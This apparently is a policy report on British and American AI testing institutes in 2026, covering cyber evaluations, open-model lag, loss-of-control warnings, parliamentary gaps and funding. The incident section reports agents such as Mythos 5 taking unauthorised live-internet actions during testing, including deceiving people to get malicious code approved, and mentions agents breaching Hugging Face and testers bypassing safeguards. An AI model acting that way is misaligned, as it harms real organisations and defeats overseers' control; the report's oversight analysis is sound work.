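AISI also studied ordinary use, because people who take part in an experiment have agreed to a conversation they might avoid at home. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. Two randomised trials then found that chatbots and internet searches improved people's political knowledge by almost exactly the same amount. These findings are compatible with those of the persuasion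 experiments, since a model that can persuade when someone sets it up to do so does not necessarily mislead a voter who asks it a question. AISI notes that other studies have found larger effects on belief in misinformation.

### What a minister could conclude from one result

In July 2026 AISI published a comparison of open-weight and closed models. Developers of closed models keep the parameters private, so they can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Once the parameters are public, people can remove the safeguards and keep copies permanently. Defenders therefore have time to prepare before open models catch up with closed ones.

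For AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers gave two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. They also ran models ten times on The Last Ones. They then looked for the closed model that performed most like each open model and counted the months between their release dates.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
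| Similar closed models on narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Result on The Last Ones | As far as Opus 4.5, less than 7 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of one long range run | About $46 | $1.19 |

AISI estimated the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The same range run cost about $85 with either Opus model.

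Britain's defenders could reasonably plan on having months before criminals can download a model that hacks as well as today's best. The matches on narrow tasks stayed the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 20 times as many tokens. Outside data in the Trends Report showed a similar gap in general ability, between four and eight months. The open models may be slightly closer than these figures suggest, since the testers made no special effort to get the best out of them. The low prices strengthen the case for preparing early, because an attacker with a cheap model can afford many more attempts.

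AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months does not reliably predict when an open model will match a particular closed one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Adding the lag would put an open equivalent between August and November, but AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. A joint British and American test of a newer open model, Kimi K3, supports that caution. In July, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, The Decoder reports.

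The study does not show that the open models can break into a well-run bank, because AISI's ranges have no staff defending the network and no penalty for setting off an alarm. It covers only cyber abilities, so the gap in biology could be longer or shorter. The narrowing is also less certain than the headline suggests, since the newer estimate of 4 to 7 months overlaps with the earlier 6 to 10 and rests on two models. The study does not settle whether to restrict open models, because AISI did not measure their benefits, such as private use on a company's own computers. The result does justify telling hospitals and utilities to fix known weaknesses this year, and AISI addresses its advice to defenders.

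### When the test itself is a risk

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges in which seven models made 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people to get it approved, but a human reviewer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm.

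Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but the set-up made such actions more likely. To measure the models' full ability, AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The public cannot use the models in this configuration, so the rate of about one run in five does not indicate how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. The tests do show that the behaviour is possible, and AISI had not expected anything so serious.

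AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that staff had tightened internet controls, added monitoring during tests and reconsidered test design, and that most testing could resume. Meanwhile, AISI had built a simulation of the same kind of behaviour. In it, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

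The incident also exposed a problem of timing. AISI focused much of its work on the period just before a model's release, but these agents were unreleased versions acting inside a research system. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, states that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, and that risks now appear during development itself. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, places the gaps in the cycles of training and evaluation. A test shortly before release comes too late to catch a model that causes harm during training or internal use.

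AISI has begun working on this earlier stage. By July 2026 its staff were testing the monitors that frontier companies use on their own internal systems. The October publication is meant to help develop better practices, which might later inform formal standards. It is expressly not intended to impose requirements. To test models during development, AISI would need much deeper access than a connection to a nearly finished model, and developers would again have to agree to it.

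## Britain in 2026: an official warning and the case for legal powers

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, his stated priorities were the cost of living, regional devolution and social care. On 30 November he told MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" in AI, citing AISI among his sources. A Commons committee had already listed ten gaps in Britain's protection against frontier AI on 18 November, including the lack of any legal power to obtain a model for testing or to stop its release. Ministers share much of the committee's alarm but have not agreed to introduce these powers.

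### A letter and a statement

AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote Burnham a four-page letter dated Sunday 29 November. They judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI had reason for doubt, because it had broken through the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the methods may still work on more powerful systems, so the judgement is a reason for caution rather than a prediction of failure.

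AISI published the letter at Burnham's request the next afternoon, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. His main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Developers already use models to write code and run experiments. If a model could design and train its own successor, and the successor could do the same job better, each generation might arrive faster than the last. The people nominally in charge might no longer understand the changes well enough to approve or reject them.

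It is uncertain how close we are to AI development that involves little or no human input, and the government's wording varies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports Burnham's view that "it looks like we could be approaching" that moment, then quotes him as saying the world "is approaching" the tipping point. The more cautious wording is closer to what anyone outside the companies can know.

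Burnham consulted company leaders as well as AISI. On Saturday 28 November he asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sir Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, what they were seeing in their own research and how much the pace of progress worried them. Executives know best how much of their companies' research AI already does, but they also have products to sell and rivals to think about. AISI has no such commercial interest, though it relies on the same companies for much of what it knows about their internal systems. Without AISI, the prime minister would have had to rely far more on what the executives told him.

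The statement brought loss of control back to the centre of British policy. Ministers had left it out of the announcement when they renamed the institute in February 2025. Burnham now wants other countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and to adopt four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
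- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

If AISI's directors are right about current methods, nobody can yet guarantee the first of these for more powerful systems. A law could require openness, incident reporting and independent checks, but Burnham did not propose one. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

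Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The G20 is a suitable forum because it includes both the United States and China, but it cannot enforce what its members agree. A compact would therefore bind developers only in countries that wrote it into law.

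Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, a group of ministers who will settle questions that cross departments, with himself as chair. Its task is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", so the same ministers will be responsible for both promoting AI and managing its risks. The committee gives AI the prime minister's attention but adds no power over companies.

### Where AISI now sits

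Burnham abolished DSIT, the department that housed AISI, soon after he took office. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how he spread responsibility for technology across government. In September, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026).

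AISI has probably moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, writes from there, and the Cabinet Office led the government's October announcement on AI risks, with AISI as one of three partners. The evidence is indirect, and AISI's website still listed it as part of DSIT when the institute posted the letter to Burnham. If AISI has moved, it has left a ministry with an industry to promote for one much closer to the prime minister. That would give it easier access to him but less independence from his political needs.

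### Defending the likely targets

The government had announced measures on 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Two pilots had used frontier models to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems, and ministers decided to extend them. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the state's cyber defence agency, began working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers also promised to look at how operators could identify and report near misses.

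The main legal instrument is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would set stricter security standards for organisations that run essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, and extend the rules to data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT. All of them would have to report a serious attack within 24 hours. In October ministers said they would explore strengthening the bill and the wider regime against AI risks, including loss of control. The bill's duties fall mainly on organisations that an AI system might attack. The developer of a model that attacked a hospital would have no matching duty to let anyone test the model first.

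In the last week of November, hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits. Burnham said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing. He ordered an urgent inquiry into the cause, an expert-led review at DWP and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. The bill did not clearly cover government services, so ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether to include those services.

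The attack supports the case for better defences more than the warning about loss of control. The government has said so far that people may have used AI as a tool, which would be misuse. An inquiry might still reveal which model they used and whether its developer could have stopped them, which would be relevant to the argument about regulating developers.

### How much money goes to AISI

The Budget of 28 October allocated £500 million to frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office. This was in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review. AISI receives much less than the full £500 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four security items.

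| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for a new laboratory | £165 million |
| AISI, for testing, research and technical standards | £120 million |
| A centre that uses AI to find cyber weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents for defence | £60 million |

These add up to £415 million, and the Treasury's list does not link them to the £500 million. If AISI's £120 million is part of the £500 million, it makes up just under a quarter of it. AISI's sum is more than the £100 million that launched the 2023 taskforce, but the Treasury gives no period for it, so the yearly increase is unclear. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) gives a larger Budget figure of more than £700 million, but this combines AI safety with support for British technology firms.

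OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, which let its scientists use the companies' models for free. That is up to twice the £100 million the state is putting into the laboratory. The arrangement may produce good science, but it gives ministers another reason to stay on good terms with two companies they might have to regulate.

### The ten gaps

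The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry with a hearing on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and heard last from AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

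In its report of 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes an economic case for safety. It cites estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity, and it calculates that the economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The committee argues that these gains depend on trust, which recent incidents have damaged. Ministers made a similar argument in 2023 and 2025 without concluding that developers needed new legal duties. The committee finds ten gaps:

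1. No definition of acceptable harm, and no risk thresholds
2. No statutory power to obtain access to models
3. No independent verification of developers' safety claims
4. Too little control over training, containment and use inside a company before release
5. No evidence of safety before release
6. No mandatory reporting of incidents
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment
8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
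9. Weak liability and redress for people whom AI harms
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers

On **model access**, AISI can test only what a developer agrees to share. This became a political issue after a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell. A useful law would have to specify which models it covered, when testers could ask for them and what happened if a company refused. It would also have to specify how much access testers got, since a right to send questions to a finished model would add little.

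Independent **verification** means checking the claims a company makes about its own work. A developer that reports a model as safe has usually chosen the tests, run them and decided which results to publish. A verifier would repeat some of the tests or inspect the records behind them. AISI does part of this work but does not certify systems. Ministers accept the principle, which is one of Burnham's guardrails, and in October the Cabinet Office promised to support British firms and researchers in the field. It is harder to decide who should pay, because a verifier paid by developers has a reason to be lenient.

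The case for mandatory **incident reporting** grew stronger during 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of this and similar incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the firms that the agents had breached. California already has a reporting law, but state officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below its threshold. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but their rules do not require an independent investigation. A British law could therefore miss important incidents or leave them uninvestigated unless Parliament set a low threshold and assigned someone to investigate. The law should also cover government testers, because no law on AI incidents required AISI to publish the account it gave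 in July of its own agents' unauthorised actions.

Without a **power to halt deployment**, the developer decides whether to release a model that AISI thinks is too dangerous. In October Narayan told companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but he could not order them to comply. A power to halt would need the thresholds in the committee's first gap, since a company could otherwise challenge any order as arbitrary. For open-weight models, the government would have to use it before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. It would not apply to systems that a company uses only internally, which the fourth gap covers.

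The committee suggests that Britain may need to combine five approaches to close all ten gaps: targeted regulation of known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It also wants the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

### The objections

AISI is not a regulator, and giving it a regulator's powers could make it worse at what it does well. Engineers can discuss a weakness frankly with testers who have no power to punish them, but would probably consult a lawyer first if the same office could fine their company. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

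This is a good argument against turning AISI into an enforcement office, but a weaker one against statutory powers in general, because Parliament could give them to someone else. British aviation already separates the two jobs, with one body investigating accidents and another regulating airlines. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risk is acceptable, which would leave AISI to supply the evidence. In September, a second group of parliamentarians, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). That body's remit would be much wider than frontier AI. The main concerns in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) include discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy.

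If AISI could compel companies to cooperate, it might also lose the goodwill it relies on. Companies now give its staff some things that would be hard to write into a statute, such as models with their filters switched off and early warning of new abilities. A company under a legal duty might hand over only what the law listed. But goodwill has already failed to secure access at least once, during the 17-day interruption in the autumn. Parliament could write the power as a reserve, for use only after a company had refused a reasonable request. That would leave the voluntary arrangements in place and strengthen AISI's position when it negotiates them. No country's experience yet shows whether a reserve power would damage cooperation.

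The risk to recruitment is probably smaller. AISI pays less than the companies, so it has to attract researchers with interesting work, and guaranteed access to the newest models would make the work more interesting. A separate body could hire the lawyers and inspectors needed for enforcement. More power would also mean more scrutiny, and AISI has not always been ready for it. In a letter published by UK Parliament, the business committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away.

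The most serious objection is that most of the best models come from American and Chinese companies, which the committee itself describes as beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could still attach conditions to selling a model in Britain, as the European Union does in its own market. But Britain is a smaller market, and a company might delay its products there or leave. Even an effective ban would offer limited protection, since a criminal abroad could use a model banned in Britain to attack a British hospital.

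That argument is strongest against a power to halt deployment. Early access and prompt incident reports would be useful even if Britain could not stop any release, because hospitals and utilities could prepare before attackers had the same abilities. The case for a legal right to access and a duty to report is therefore strong now. A power to halt releases would achieve much less unless other countries adopted something similar, and ministers would first have to decide how much risk is too much. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that experts still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are.

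### The government's answer so far

Ministers have kept open the option of a law on frontier developers without committing to one. Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Narayan promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary", but the bill before him was on cyber security.

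In another letter published by UK Parliament, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient after the Hugging Face breach, or was considering new statutory requirements. Burnham's statement of 30 November left that choice open.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was more direct. In *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, published on 6 December, Corbett (2026) reports him saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, and that Britain could not slow the most advanced AI through domestic legislation. He is right about the limits of a British law, but the committee had asked for less than he rejected. It wrote that no single approach would be enough, and it wants a convention alongside domestic measures. A law that helped ministers find out sooner what a model could do would be worth having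 even if it did not slow AI development.

Burnham's international plan also makes it harder to avoid the question of what Britain requires at home. He wants countries to agree that developers should report incidents quickly and accept independent checks, but Britain does not yet require frontier developers to do either. Other governments may ask why they should go first. Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so a formal answer would be due by mid-January 2027, early in Britain's G20 presidency.

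## The United States: one testing office under three names

Most of the frontier developers that Britain cannot regulate are American, so the US government is better placed to oversee them. But its main technical office for this is small and has never had power over a company. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under all three names it has been part of NIST, the measurement and standards agency.

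### Biden's order and the first institute

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, on 30 October 2023. The order put a legal duty on frontier developers, which Britain has still not done. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. Biden also told NIST to write guidelines for testing models.

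Two days later the Commerce Department announced the institute, which would do much of this technical work. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* describes it as the federal hub for AI evaluation and standards, with more than 280 organisations in its consortium. Biden's order required companies to report to the government but not to give the institute's testers access to their models.

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements giving the testers access to major new models before and after release. In November the institute and AISI published their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the American testers routinely got round its built-in safeguards. The two institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December. The American institute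 had also drafted guidance for developers on preventing misuse of their models. This was a modest output for 14 months, though the office had started with no staff and $10 million.

### A new president and a speech in Paris

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting duty ended with it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reports but had not finished it. The institute survived because the order had not created it, and its future was now up to the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. On 23 January Trump signed another order, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan.

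Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He acknowledged that some safety concerns remained, but mainly complained that excessive regulation could kill a young industry and that foreign governments were tightening the rules on American companies. The administration left the institute's staff out of the summit, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, departed the same month. Britain dropped "safety" from its own institute's name three days after the speech.

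### The advisory boards

Biden's order had also called for an AI Safety and Security Board to advise the homeland security secretary on critical infrastructure. In April 2024 the secretary named its 22 members, who included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. In November 2024 they published a framework that divided responsibility for the safe use of AI in essential services among developers, cloud companies, operators and government. On the day Trump revoked the order, the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including this one.

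The board was a weak source of independent advice about AI developers because several of its members ran AI companies. But it brought those companies together with airlines and energy suppliers, which would suffer in a large AI-enabled attack.

Trump kept the name of a second body, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, but replaced Biden's council with a new one in January 2025. In 2026 he asked its members for a report on AI risks. The National AI Advisory Committee has a firmer legal basis, because Congress required it in a 2020 law.

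### CAISI and the AI Action Plan

The American office's new name almost kept the word "safety." On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft press release gave the office largely the same duties as before. Days later, Lutnick announced the name CAISI instead, which dropped the word. He had already described what he wanted at an awards ceremony on 27 May. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him saying that people want somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and then adding, "we're not going to regulate it."

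NIST (2025) announced that CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. Its staff would still sign voluntary agreements and test models for dangerous abilities. They would also study the AI systems of foreign adversaries and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". This last task gave a testing office the job of pressing the complaint Vance had made in Paris. It is in tension with the others, because the staff who find a dangerous ability in an American model must also argue against foreign rules that might address it.

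Trump's advisers published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan aimed to win a race, with sections on faster innovation, infrastructure and international leadership, but it gave CAISI more to do than Vance's speech had suggested. CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The plan also put NIST in charge of developing "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models", work that NIST shares with CAISI. In the slide presentation *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) describe another of the plan's tasks, which was to bring AI into the standards and procedures that governments and companies follow when systems fail. CAISI was also to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results where appropriate.

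CAISI's publications listed by NIST include a report on the statistics of evaluating language models, another on the challenges of monitoring models after release, and an April 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI systems that federal offices might buy. That agreement may be important because a customer as large as the federal government can insist on tests that no law requires.

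### Two directors and a halt to reports

The office's troubles in 2026 began in April, when the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director and dropped him within days. A department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided against Burns while he was still going through the hiring process. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of hostility towards Anthropic. The administration had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The motive is plausible but unproven. Either way, researchers with experience at Anthropic now have a reason to hesitate to apply, and few other people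 know frontier models as well.

Chris Fall took the post and resigned after three months. According to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head of CAISI as well. In early November the office still had no permanent leader.

In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no explanation, and Transformer's sources say testing continued. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes this as a pause while officials carried out Executive Order 14409, Trump's new order on testing frontier models. Officials were increasingly worried that criminals could use models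 such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons.

That worry justifies withholding the details of an attack, but not necessarily a model's scores or a general finding that its safeguards are weak. Members of both parties objected to the halt. In a letter published by his office (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and that businesses had used CAISI's reports to avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the National Security Agency's part in testing but wanted CAISI to work alongside the agency and publish what it could. Khanna (2026), a senior House Democrat, asked Lutnick to justify by 1 September the halt, the changes of director and the missing web pages.

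The halt was less complete than some accounts suggest. On 17 July CAISI released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese open-weight model that AISI also tested that month. CAISI judged the model similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and similar in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6. AISI also found that it matched Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. CAISI found that the model would help develop cyber exploits and refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. Later in July CAISI and AISI published their joint test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

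Both July reports concern Chinese models, and NIST's list of recent work includes no new assessment of an American model, the kind most Americans use. The assessments of Chinese models have also become narrower. Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship, which the Action Plan had singled out, and the key findings on GLM-5.2 include none.

### The third name

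In late September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as reported in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The term covers ordinary AI as well as systems smarter than people. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had the new label by 30 September, and CAISI became CAISSI that autumn.

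The mandate hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is still industry's contact point, and it keeps the voluntary agreements and the opposition to foreign regulation. CAISSI leads only unclassified evaluations, and its staff are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not listed. Staff could still study it, since "such as" leaves the list open, but they would have to argue that the risk was demonstrable. They are also to look for backdoors and covert, malicious behaviour, but only in adversaries' systems, even though an American model could also deceive its operators.

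CAISSI has continued to publish guidance. On 24 November it asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model's help. CAISSI has also published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models, the stage at which AISI's agents attacked outside targets in July. Such guidance can improve other people's tests, but the public cannot learn from it how a particular model performed.

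### The budget

Congress gave the office "up to" $10 million for fiscal year 2026, within at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ. The $10 million is a ceiling, so the office may receive less. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts that amount at about an eighth of the annual budget of AISI, the British institute. Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, which brings the American office to about $15 million, and calculates that AISI has almost six times as much. The two comparisons are compatible, as they imply British budgets of about $80 million and just under $90 million. AISI also has more than three times the staff.

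CAISI's team was small but strong. Transformer describes its technical talent as among the best in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. But its public results are uneven. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. A bigger budget would probably help, but the contrast with AISI also reflects how much each government lets its testers say.

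The White House that stopped the reports has also asked to more than double the office's budget. A budget presentation by NIST (2026) shows a plan to raise the office's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The stated purpose is to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", which has more to do with promoting American AI than with catastrophic risk.

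### Closer to the White House

By November 2026, officials had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to make policy in the public's interest. Others think being closer to the president could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money.

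The case for giving the office influence is stronger than it may look, because the office had gained little from its distance from decision-makers. In 2026 the government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in both decisions. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and officials briefed Fall on what the model could do, but senior advisers and business leaders with access to the president mainly determined the outcome.

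Critics can point to events from the same year. White House officials stopped CAISI's publications without a reporting line, and a closer relationship gives them more opportunities to interfere before staff write a finding down. Burnham now has testers close to him too, but he asked AISI to publish its warning. CAISI's staff have no comparable outlet for a finding about an American model. The arrangement's informality makes it worse, because staff face pressure from above without a guaranteed part in any decision. The promise of money is weaker still, because Congress sets the budget and the president can only request funds. The new reporting line would be a reasonable trade for influence if CAISI could publish results on its own authority, but it can't, so the arrangement looks bad for everyone outside the government.

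### The bill to put the office into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to establish the office in law. The House Science Committee unanimously approved his AI Security and Innovation Act on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. It also calls for a study of whether to move the office out of NIST and give it more powers.

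Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer explains that a House rule kept bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on how many critical technical experts the office may hire, leaving both questions for later negotiations. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

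A statute would make the office hard to abolish and might help it recruit people who want a stable job. It would not by itself have prevented the events of 2026. A president could still dismiss a director, and officials could still hold back a report, unless Congress wrote a fixed term or a duty to publish into the law. The committee has not decided where the office belongs. Some members have discussed the departments of Energy, State and War, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth. Energy has supercomputers and long experience with weapons secrets, but a move there could make publication even rarer.

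### Proposals that would bind developers

Earlier in 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, co-sponsored a modest bill by the Republican Todd Young that would write the office into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. On 7 October she proposed a much broader six-point framework, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Under it, NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, including ways to address loss of control and agents that escape their testing environments. Government and outside testers would test the models continuously, independent auditors would check compliance, and developers would have to disclose risks and report serious incidents.

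This would fill several of the gaps that British MPs found in their own country's rules, but Cantwell has published principles rather than a bill. An aide said that the penalties, which could be civil or criminal, would be decided in later discussions. Until then, nobody can tell how binding the system would be. NIST would also have to become a different kind of agency, since companies contest standards much harder once a breach can cost them money.

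In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise with the industry that combined new federal rules with a temporary block on state AI laws (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The draft would have authorised $100 million for CAISI, moved it out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing private auditors. Each frontier developer would have needed a licensed auditor but could have ignored the auditor's recommendations. By September the two were promoting a measure called the Frontier Act. It would require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and it kept a three-year block on state laws about AI development.

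The block on state laws is the main obstacle to the compromise. Companies want one national rule, but some Democrats and safety advocates do not want to trade state laws for weaker federal ones. Trahan's best argument is that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "where the public can see it", rather than inside the national security agencies. However, the public has been able to see very little of the department's AI safety work since June.

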